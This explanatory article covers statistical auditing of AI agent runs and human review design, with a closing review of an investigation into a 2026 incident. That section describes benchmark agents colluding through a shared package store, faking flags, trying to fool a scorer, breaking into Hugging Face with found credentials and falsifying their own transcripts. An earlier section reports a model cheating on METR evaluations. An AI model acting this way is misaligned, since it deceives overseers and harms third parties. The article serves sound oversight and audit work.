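Suppose people had found no violations in the random 600. The rule of three puts the upper 95% limit on the violation rate at about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs read. For 600 runs the limit is 0.5%, so up to 95 violations could remain among the 19,000. The rule comes from the chance that *n* random runs contain no violation, which is (1 − *p*)^*n* if the true rate is *p*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

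The rule holds only if the reader recognises every violation. If the reader catches only a share *d* of them, the chance of finding one in any given run falls from *p* to *p* × *d*, and the limit rises to 3/(*n* × *d*). When a reader finds no violations in 600 runs, the limit is therefore 1%, or 190 violations, if the reader catches half of them, and 950 violations if the reader catches a tenth. If nobody has measured the detection rate, finding none doesn't set a limit.

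Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe tests of their company's agent, which takes food and drink orders. An automated check, run alongside an AI judge, decided whether each test conversation passed, and it passed all 100. The rule of three would have put the failure rate below 3%, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. The check had caught none of them, so the same rule could be used to put its detection rate at no more than 13%. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the check might do better with ordinary customers.

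### Checking the readers

Auditors often describe an AI reader's reliability by its rate of agreement with people, which can be badly misleading when violations are rare. By the estimates above, the AI reader in the refund audit agrees with people on 98.4% of the surviving runs, while a program that never flagged anything would agree on 98.6%.

Two other measures are more informative:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of violations that the reader flags, which is the detection rate of 65%.
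- **Specificity** is the share of other runs that it leaves unflagged. The AI reader flagged 220 of an estimated 19,125 runs without a confirmed violation, so its specificity is about 98.85%. This counts the 20 undecidable runs as if they had complied.

To measure both rates, people need to label some flagged and some unflagged runs without seeing the AI reader's verdict. The auditor should choose these runs at random from the records under audit, because the reader's accuracy on a set of clear examples may not hold for those records. The report can then give the counts behind each rate and the reader's model, version and instructions.

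Auditors should test every step from the transcript to the flag. In another set of 220 conversations, the AI judge studied by Zhang and colleagues noted a suspected bug in 125, yet the automated check failed none of them. The check responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests, and nobody had connected it to the judge's scores or notes. The scoring form was also too narrow, with categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation. Of 114 notes about order confirmations or cart contents, 113 ended up under brand voice. An auditor who tested only the judge's notes would have thought the system much better than it was.

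A single detection rate can also hide large differences between kinds of violation. The same judge was better at catching faults visible in one reply, such as the use of the wrong language, than faults that required comparing several turns. A refund without approval is closer to the second kind, because the AI reader has to compare the request, any approval and the payment. If the refund auditor tested the AI reader mainly on rude messages, the auditor would learn little about how well it finds missing approvals.

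Human labels contain errors too. When two people independently labelled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one reported defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61 because most conversations had no defect. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect.

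The refund auditor could have a second person reread some of the 1,000 transcripts, then report how often the two readers disagreed. If readers caught only 90% of the violations in the transcripts they read, in both flagged and unflagged runs, the estimate would rise from 275 to about 306.

### Correcting a raw count of flags

In June, people read every flagged run, so false alarms were not counted as violations. If the operator relies on the AI reader's flags alone next month to save money, the count could be too high or too low, because false alarms raise it and missed violations lower it. In June the AI reader raised 400 flags for an estimated 275 violations. The same reader would raise more flags than there were violations if the true violation rate was below about 3.2%, and fewer if it was above that.

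The usual correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from a 1978 paper on screening tests. Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, it follows from a simple equation for where flags come from:

> flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

> true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

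Suppose the AI reader flags 500 of 20,000 refunds in July, or 2.5%. With June's sensitivity and specificity, the corrected rate is (0.025 + 0.9885 − 1) ÷ (0.6545 + 0.9885 − 1), which is 2.1%, or about 420 violations.

This result is sensitive to small changes in specificity. If the specificity were 98.5% instead of 98.85%, the estimate would fall to about 313. At 97.5%, false alarms could explain every flag, and the estimate would be zero. When violations are rare, any correction is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which 0.1% of items break the rules and the AI labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so about half of its flags are false.

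The interval around a corrected rate has to account for uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity as well as in the flag rate. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Intervals based on the raw scores almost never contained the true value, while intervals that accounted for both kinds of uncertainty did so about 95% of the time. In one of their examples, about 200 human labels were enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. That width may be enough to compare two chatbots, but it would be useless for refunds, where the violation rate is around 1.4%.

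There are also conditions under which an auditor shouldn't use the correction at all:

- **The reader is close to guessing.** If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the formula divides by zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting *J*, which is their sum minus 1. The AI reader's *J* in June was 0.64. The interval widens roughly in proportion to 1/*J*, so a reader with a *J* of 0.1 would give one about six times as wide.
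- **The reader flagged nothing.** The formula then returns zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate. This is what happened with the ordering agent, where Zhang and colleagues concluded that only independent human review could supply an estimate.
- **The reader's accuracy has changed.** Fiedler had an AI judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's *J* was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for the other. Using the same correction for both can reverse a comparison, making the worse model look better with apparently high confidence.

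If the operator changes the agent's model, the AI reader or its instructions in July, it needs new human labels before it can reuse June's rates. Even without such a change, it would be sensible to read a small random sample in July, because customers and their refund requests also change.

### Runs that share a cause or communicate

Statistical formulas often treat runs as independent, but one fault can affect hundreds of them. Suppose most of June's violations happened on a single afternoon, when no supervisor was available and the agent stopped waiting for approval. For predicting July, these violations are closer to one event than to 183, because July's total will depend on whether such an afternoon happens again.

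This problem does not affect the interval of 200 to 456 for June, because the auditor drew the 600 runs at random from a fixed list and is estimating only how many violations that list contains. The interval would be too narrow if the auditor had read blocks of neighbouring runs. If a sample of *n* runs comes in blocks of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same block, the sample gives about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent runs. With a correlation of 0.1, 600 runs in blocks of 30 give about as much information as 154 independent runs.

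One remedy is to calculate the interval by resampling whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether points made by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The 65,704 pairs of points came from only 82 papers, so the researchers drew 82 papers at random from these, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result. They did this 10,000 times to see how much the result varied. An auditor predicting future refunds could resample days, supervisors or harness versions in the same way, and should state in the report which grouping they used.

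Uncertainty is harder to estimate when agents communicate, because one agent's message can change what all the others do. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face had been exchanging messages, so they aren't 700 independent tests of how often an agent would attack on its own, and the whole group may count as only one.

### When the result depends on a rule

A larger sample can't settle what should count as a violation. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran into this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

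| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The first interval ends at 40 hours, well below the other two estimates. It assumes the first rule is correct, so it leaves out any uncertainty about the rule itself. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would think the measurement much more certain than it was.

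Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, which is why that interval is so wide. METR identified its standard method, published all three results and said it considered none of them robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

The refund auditor can do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose that in 30 of the 183 violations, a supervisor approved the item's price before payment, but the agent also refunded the postage. The decision rule counts these as violations because the agent paid more than the supervisor approved. The operator could reasonably object that the policy requires a person to approve the refund but doesn't mention the exact amount.

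The auditor would then report 183 confirmed violations under the decision rule and 153 under the operator's reading. If the AI reader flagged all 30 of these runs, the estimated total falls from 275 (200 to 456) to 245 (170 to 426). Both readings contradict the claim that a person approved every refund. The main figure should still come from the rule fixed in advance, since otherwise the operator could keep proposing new readings until one gave a low enough number.

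### How likely a finding is, and how good its evidence is

Some uncertain statements in an audit report, such as a lead about why an agent split a refund, don't come from a sample. Auditors tend to describe these in words like "likely" or "high confidence". Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, whereas confidence concerns the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement. For example, someone can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads if the evidence for it is excellent.

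US intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) both have rules for keeping these apart. The intelligence rules are in a directive known as ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Analysts must use a fixed set of likelihood terms, and must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The IPCC's rules are in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The two scales give different meanings to the same words:

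| Term | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (ICD 203); about as likely as not (IPCC) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

Readers don't reliably follow either scale. In an international study described by Fordham University, people read sentences from IPCC reports, and most took "very likely", which should mean over 90%, to mean around 70%. Adding the numbers to the sentence helped considerably, and for the most extreme terms it doubled the share of people who understood them as intended. A conversion table elsewhere in the document helps less. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that giving people the IPCC's table only slightly reduced the mismatch. An auditor who writes "likely" should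 therefore put the range next to it every time.

Confidence levels have caused even more confusion. National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper based on information up to April 2019, traces some of it to the 2007 version of ICD 203, which required confidence levels without defining them. Agencies mostly agreed on the terms "high", "moderate" and "low" but used different criteria for them, and many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The 2015 rule about separate sentences didn't end the confusion. Likelihood and confidence also aren't fully independent. The paper gives "almost certainly" with "low confidence" as a nonsensical combination, since weak evidence can't justify near certainty.

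The IPCC's approach is more useful to an auditor because it breaks confidence into parts that a reader can check. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate the agreement as low, medium or high, and explain both ratings in the text. They may then use the two ratings to derive a confidence level, which readers should not interpret as a probability.

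Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn against using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. An auditor who wrote that the agent was about as likely as not to have broken the policy in the 20 undecidable refunds would be claiming to know that the chance was near 50%. Because an hour of the approval log is missing, the auditor has no basis for that figure or any other.

For the estimate of 275 violations, the auditor can give the interval and describe the evidence in a separate sentence: "The payment and approval records come from systems outside the harness, but the company runs both." The suspicion that the agent split refunds to avoid approval is based on one remark in one transcript, so the auditor should call the evidence limited and not assign the suspicion a probability.

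## Which cases should go to a human reviewer, and with what material?

No calculation can settle the 20 undecidable refunds in the invented audit. Someone has to find another record of the missing hour or decide how the company should treat the refunds without one. The report therefore needs a review entry point, where the auditor gives a person a named question and the material needed to decide it.

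A general remark that "human review is recommended" is not enough, because it doesn't specify which cases to review, what to decide about them or when, and it lets each reader assume that somebody else is dealing with them.

### When to send a case to a person

An undecidable verdict is the most obvious reason to send a case to a human reviewer, but if the verdict comes from an AI reader, a person should first check that the records really can't settle the case. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The systems could answer "yes", "no", "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". When they answered "lack of data", they were right only 54% of the time, although their average stated confidence was 84%. Sending every indeterminate answer to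 a clinician required slightly less review on average than a rule based on confidence alone (49% of cases against 53%), although the researchers had expected it to waste effort.

Readers may also disagree about whether a supervisor's "fine by me" is an approval or small talk. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), an AI judge voted three times on each case. Its verdict matched a person's in 95% of the unanimous cases but in only two of the four split ones. Four cases are too few to prove much, but detecting a split vote takes almost no effort. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers flag ambiguous runs for a second review and settle remaining disagreements by rechecking the same recorded evidence. If two people still disagree, the rule is probably unclear or a record is missing.

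Low confidence is a third reason to send a case to a human, such as when the AI reader is unsure whether an approval matches a refund because the customer has two accounts. But a model's stated confidence is a weak guide to its errors. Chatrath and colleagues measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, and the systems scored between 0.56 and 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An alternative is to learn from past mistakes. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes this approach for content moderation, in which a second model predicts when the first is likely to be wrong and sends those cases to people.

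Some cases are serious enough that a person should review them even when confidence in the verdict is high. Suppose the records clearly show that the agent paid £9,000 into a supervisor's own account. The supervisor could lose their job over this finding, so a person should check the evidence before the auditor issues the report. An overall error rate counts a wrong verdict in this case the same as a wrong verdict on a £101 refund. Chatrath and colleagues therefore allow for a separate limit on the harm that errors cause.

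If a record may have been altered, the case should go to a reviewer who can obtain an independent copy. An example is an approval log that no longer matches the fingerprint the auditor took in July. Rereading the log is unlikely to help, since the human panel tested by Dai and colleagues missed most altered records.

A pure question of judgement, such as the dispute over refunded postage, should go to the owner of the policy, because no record can settle it. In the clinical study, the correct answer was "lack of data" for 123 cases and "medically ambiguous" for 27. An auditor should also separate these two groups, because another search might find missing data but would not resolve an ambiguity.

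### What the reviewer needs

A review entry point should contain:

- the exact question and the permitted answers, including "cannot tell"
- the evidence on both sides, with a reference to each place in the records
- what the auditor has already tried
- the record that would settle the question, and who holds it
- the person who has the authority to decide
- the deadline
- what happens if nobody decides by then

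Authority matters because a junior analyst may understand the question but be unable to make the IT department release a backup. The last item prevents a case from being marked as a pass because nobody responded.

*SecondChance* (2026), which tests how well agents recover from errors, is a good model for what to give reviewers. Its reviewers received the agent's error, the full conversation, the tool calls and results, and the agent's policy. They answered six narrow questions about each case, including whether the user had explicitly agreed to a correction after the agent described it. Only the user's own words counted as consent. Reviewers judged each action by what the agent knew at the time, and answered "Unsure" whenever the record didn't settle a question.

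Two reviewers, working separately and without seeing the AI's answers, agreed with each other and with the AI on all 60. Both reviewers had co-written the paper, and they covered only ten conversations, so the result doesn't show how the packet would work with outside reviewers and harder cases.

The agent's final message is often not enough for a reviewer to judge a case, though reviewing the whole conversation takes longer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

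Once the reviewer has decided, the auditor should record the outcome in the report, with the date, the reviewer's role, the evidence and the reason. Otherwise, a later reader may not know that the question was settled. If the decision changes a total, the auditor should update the total and keep the old figure visible.

### One entry point for 20 refunds

The 20 undecidable refunds all result from the same missing hour, so they need to share one entry point so that the reviewer doesn't search for that hour 20 times.

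| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Question | Did a supervisor approve each of these refunds after the agent asked and before it paid? Answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" for each |
| Cases | 20 runs, listed in an attachment with their order numbers and the times of each request and payment |
| Cause | The approval log has no entries from 10:00 to 11:00 on 18 June 2026 |
| Evidence for approval | In all 20 transcripts, the agent states that a supervisor approved. The log jumps from entry 11,502 to entry 11,529, so 26 entries are missing |
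| Evidence against approval | The agent made the same statement in 60 of the confirmed violations. The missing entries may belong to other refunds |
| Already tried | Asked for a backup of the log, which does not cover that hour. Searched for approvals that supervisors entered late, and found none |
| Record that would settle it | The email that the approval system sends to a supervisor after each approval. The email provider holds copies for 60 days |
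| Who decides | The head of internal audit, who can order the release of the emails and does not manage the refunds team |
| Deadline | 7 August 2026. The provider deletes the emails on 17 August |
| If nobody decides | The 20 refunds stay undecidable, and the lost hour remains in the report as a record-keeping finding |

An email would show that a supervisor approved a refund, and when.

Suppose the provider confirms that it holds every email from that hour, and the emails show timely approvals for 17 refunds and none for the other three. The auditor would then raise the confirmed violations from 183 to 186, and no cases would remain undecidable. The verdict on the claim would still be "contradicted".

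The 600 lost agent logs need their own entry point because they have a different cause, and the engineers who run the harness are the ones who can explain it.

### Answering some cases and passing on the rest

In selective prediction, an AI reader decides the cases where its confidence is above a threshold set by the auditor and sends the rest to people. Raising the threshold usually reduces errors among the cases the AI reader decides, but gives people more to read.

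Chatrath and colleagues calculate the reliability of the whole arrangement like this:

> reliability = share decided by AI × AI's accuracy on those cases + share sent to people × people's accuracy on those cases

With a target of 76%, Claude Sonnet 5 decided 70.4% of the clinical cases and was right on about 84% of them. If clinicians were right on 90% of the other 29.6%, as the researchers assumed, overall reliability would be 85.6%. GPT-5.4 was about as accurate as Sonnet 5 when working alone (72.8% against 72.5%), but had to send 39.2% of cases to people to meet the same target. Its stated confidence was a less reliable indicator of its mistakes.

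The results also depend heavily on how accurate the reviewers are. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, no threshold in this study can raise overall accuracy above 90%. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered the assumed reviewer accuracy to 80%, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53% to 76%. They did not measure how accurate clinicians would be on the cases sent to them.

*VERA-8B* (Liu and Chen, 2026) applies selective prediction to audit work, but its model reads company filings, not agent runs. The model looks for nine kinds of risk, such as weak internal controls or doubt about whether the company can stay in business, and must quote the passage behind each one. The system accepts a positive result automatically only if the calibrated score clearly favours it and a program has verified the quoted evidence. It accepts a negative result if the score clearly favours it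 and the model has raised no risks. Everything else, including badly formatted output, goes to a person.

| Route | Filings, of 310 | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as positive | 76 | 5 |
| Accepted as negative | 182 | 0 |
| Sent to a person | 52 | Not applicable |

The system made errors on five of the 258 filings it handled automatically, or 1.94%. Liu and Chen report that all 182 negatives were correct, so the five errors must be among the 76 positives, an error rate of 6.6%. The second rate matters much more to a company wrongly labelled as risky. The program had passed the evidence for every risk in those 76 filings, so its check did not catch these errors.

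Liu and Chen required a statistical bound on wrongly accepted cases before they would certify the system for use. The system did not meet that bound, so they did not certify it. They had only 99 filings for calibration, and even with no errors in 99 cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate would be about 3%. They published the 1.94% as the result of one test and did not guarantee it for future filings. An auditor with a promising AI reader and a small test set should do the same.

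### Why reviewers accept mistakes

Reviewers can be wrong too, especially if they have already seen an AI's answer. People tend to over-rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This is called automation bias, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

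The effect is often smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), though the advice was right in some of the 560. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias in 9.0% of cases among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had experts doing tasks from their own work, while several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. A compliance officer who bears the consequences of the decision may therefore do better than the participants with the worst results. This is uncertain because most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks,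 according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

A better display doesn't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to check a web-browsing agent's work. One display listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the evidence. People were right 77% of the time with this display and 73% without it, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful difference. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the display and 3.6 without it. The display relied on the agent's own account of its work, so it also marked requirements as met when the agent had mistakenly reported meeting them.

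These results suggest that the reviewer should write down an answer before seeing the AI reader's verdict, and that the material should not contain ticks or scores from the agent. Disagreeing should also take no more work than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

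### When there are more cases than hours

Human review is already the main check on many agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. A simple estimate can show whether reviewers have enough time for this work.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes introduced faults the automatic checks didn't catch. They knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they still missed 43 of 71 such faults. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairs, so these times are only a rough guide to reading speed.

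Suppose an AI reader sends 1,000 refund runs a month to a company's two human reviewers, who each have 60 hours for this work.

| Time per run | Hours needed for 1,000 runs | Runs read in 120 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8 minutes | 180 | 667 |
| 5.8 minutes | 97 | All 1,000 |

At the slower pace, the reviewers leave 333 runs unreviewed each month, so after three months the backlog is as large as a full month's intake. To clear the queue, they would have to work at about the speed at which the participants missed faults. A manager who looks only at the size of the queue would see the faster pace as an improvement.

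The auditor can save time by grouping cases that share a cause, as with the 20 refunds, and by putting the most serious cases first. If there are still too many to review, the report should list the unreviewed runs as open.

### Errors that never reach the queue

Human reviewers can correct only the mistakes they are sent, however many reviewers there are. In the invented refund audit, the AI reader left an estimated 95 violations unflagged. Chatrath and colleagues found that 16% to 26% of answers were wrong even in the half of cases where each system was most confident.

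Sending a human only the cases on which two AI readers disagree leaves a similar gap. For *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), two AI judges graded 3,000 answers from financial language models and disagreed on 252. A person then labelled all 252, plus another 252 on which the judges had agreed. The published agreement rates imply that both judges were wrong on 5% to 6% of the cases where they agreed. The judges agreed on so many cases that these contained more than half of the better judge's errors. A person who reviewed only the disagreements would have missed those errors.

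The auditor therefore also has to send human reviewers a random share of the settled cases, as the refund auditor did with the unflagged runs. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), people checked only a sample of the logs that an AI tool had flagged, so they could not tell how many problems the tool had missed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) adds that if the auditor sets each case's chance of human review in advance, the corrected estimate is valid even if the AI's ratings predict the human ones poorly.

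Reading unflagged runs takes time that reviewers could spend on the queue. Reading the 600 unflagged refunds at 10.8 minutes each would take 108 hours and, in the invented audit, reveal three violations. Reading only 100 would take 18 hours, but if reviewers found no violations, as many as 570 could remain among the 19,000. Reviewers should receive these runs unlabelled and mixed in with the flagged ones, because a reader who knows that a run has already passed has less reason to look closely.

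## How well did the report on the Hugging Face attack meet these requirements?

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face was much harder than a refund audit. The agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long, and the investigators had six days with the records. Even so, the 91-page report, published by Wijk and colleagues on 26 August 2026, carefully estimates how much of the agents' activity its records covered. It is weaker at providing evidence that readers can look up, and it doesn't say who should resolve its open questions. Two of the three authors work for METR and the third for Redwood Research.

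### What happened in July 2026

On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of secret data called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited that way, which means many agents had impossible tasks.

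The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they shared a store of software packages. On 8 July one of them used it to leave a message for the others, and about 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, and submitting those flags would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they wrongly expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool it.

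On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and by the next morning agents were extracting files from the company's servers. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of them used an unreleased research model, and the others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

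### What OpenAI and the investigators agreed

On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the benchmark contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI requested the last one. Agreeing on the questions first made it harder to pick ones that suited the results. However, nobody defined how much collaboration would count as "significant". This didn't affect the answer here, because the board held over 70,000 messages and files, but it might in a milder incident.

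OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts the investigators saw date from 7 July or later, and only one is from before 6 July. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three authors, gives the period in scope as 7 to 13 July in a short summary on Redwood's website. Anyone who read only the summary would not learn that the scope included eleven earlier days, for which the investigators saw hardly any transcripts.

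The full report is clear about what the agreement excluded. The investigators did not examine the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, or the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or repairs, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The other terms were:

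| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time | Two days on OpenAI's premises at first, extended to six over three visits |
| Payment | None, but OpenAI provided free credits for its models, of which the investigators used about $400,000 |
| Records | The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves |
| Models | They could use GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated |
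| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| Quotation | At most thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning, although the private report to OpenAI had over 100 |

OpenAI commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They disclose this and state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe the gap, readers would have learned this from the statement.

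Readers still have to trust the investigators' view of what was important, but this is better than the October review of OpenAI's monitoring, whose evaluators could not independently disclose redactions. The report's notes are also specific. For instance, next to a chart of how often the agents' software environments were reset, the investigators warn that they may have rounded the counts in a way they deliberately don't describe.

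### Can a reader check the findings?

Readers can check very little for themselves. The investigators quote many board messages word for word, with the name the agent used and often the time, but they don't give a run number, a step or a file fingerprint for passages from transcripts. The transcripts aren't public, and according to The Indian Express, the investigators could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices.

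More precise references would also have helped the investigators. They lost track of which agent had written one passage of reasoning they quote, and warn that it may come from a different project. They also describe an agent that had apparently decided to sacrifice its own task for an experiment, but they added this after leaving OpenAI's offices and could not confirm that the agent went through with it. Run and step numbers would have identified the source of the passage and let OpenAI check how the experiment ended.

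Because of the cap of thirty snippets, Wijk and colleagues had to paraphrase much of the reasoning, and they handled this well. Curly brackets mark every paraphrase, and angle brackets inside them mark words whose meaning was unclear. They left out one passage because even a paraphrase would have given a false sense of precision.

Most of the counting rules are in footnotes and the methodology appendix, and they affect how to read the main figures. An agent counts among the 700 attackers if it attacked Hugging Face's systems or did something clearly instrumental to the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed credentials. The investigators also state that, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Some of them may have taken part only briefly.

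The report's weakest main finding is about motive. The investigators conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. OpenAI had reported in July that the agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Part of the evidence for the new account comes from an AI reader that labelled 100 agents and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer. When the AI reader had to pick one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and task solutions or other agents' transcripts for about 30%.

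The investigators chose these 100 agents from those that joined during the busiest hour, so the sample was not random. They also had no time to check the labels carefully, and they found the two motives hard to tell apart. Since the labels depend on written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove the agents, the claim about motive is closer to a lead than a finding. The word "seemed" is appropriate, but the summary doesn't make clear that this claim has much weaker support than the message count does.

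### How much of the activity did the records cover?

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts. The copy contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to share. The reassembled entries came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

The transcripts were harder to judge, because OpenAI had selected them. To find out how many were missing, the investigators drew messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one.

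| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI selected them | Result of the tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Searched for signs of the intrusion | Not yet done |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | As above | About 30% of the messages about the attack came from these transcripts |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | Added all those that matched a search for the board's location | 99 of 100 random messages came from agents in the set |

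After the first visit, the investigators proposed a list of broader datasets but offered to publish without that data if they could describe the gap. OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would take time. During the second visit, the investigators found 15 messages about the attack in a random sample and could trace only three to the transcripts they had. They listed this as a limitation in their next draft. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages, confirmed that most of the activity was missing, and invited the investigators back to study a larger set.

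The larger set of transcripts changed the report a great deal. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying transcript entries, and only then worked out how the large joint projects had developed. If they had published after the second visit without tracing any messages, readers might have mistaken a review of 285 transcripts for a thorough investigation.

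From the final test, Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in their dataset account for "well over 95%" of the board's activity, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. The figures differ because some transcripts end early or lack a section. In the sample, they found the exact action behind 93 messages. For another six they could identify the agent but not the action, and one they could not trace at all. (The rows of their table add up to 101, probably because one message fits two of them.)

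The report doesn't give confidence intervals. The exact 95% interval for 99 out of 100 is about 94.6% to nearly 100%, so the sample alone doesn't quite support "well over 95%". For 93 out of 100, the interval is about 86% to 97%. The lower capture rate is consistent with a separate estimate that resets wiped out 3% to 4% of the agents' activity.

These percentages refer to messages on one board, but agents also communicated through other parts of the package store and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that went through the store. The investigators thought this plausible but did not check it carefully. They also say their searches could have missed rare behaviour, such as a few serious attempts to deceive people. A dataset with 90% of the activity is good evidence of what the agents usually did, but it could easily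 lack a transcript that would change a reader's view of the danger.

The report is less precise about how closely anyone looked at the transcripts. An AI reader screened all of them in twelve searches, each for a particular kind of behaviour. The investigators themselves read many messages and excerpts, and the AI reader had usually picked out the excerpts. They don't give the number of transcripts that a person read in full. They do say that they had little time to read the results of three of the twelve searches, including one for attempts to evade automated security checks.

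### Could the investigators trust the records?

OpenAI supplied both the board copy and the transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that the transcripts had been redacted, but they had to rely on OpenAI's word that they hadn't. Tracing messages gave them some protection, because if a message was on the board but no transcript contained the action that wrote it, they knew something was missing. A second writer makes the same kind of comparison possible, but here both records came from the company under investigation.

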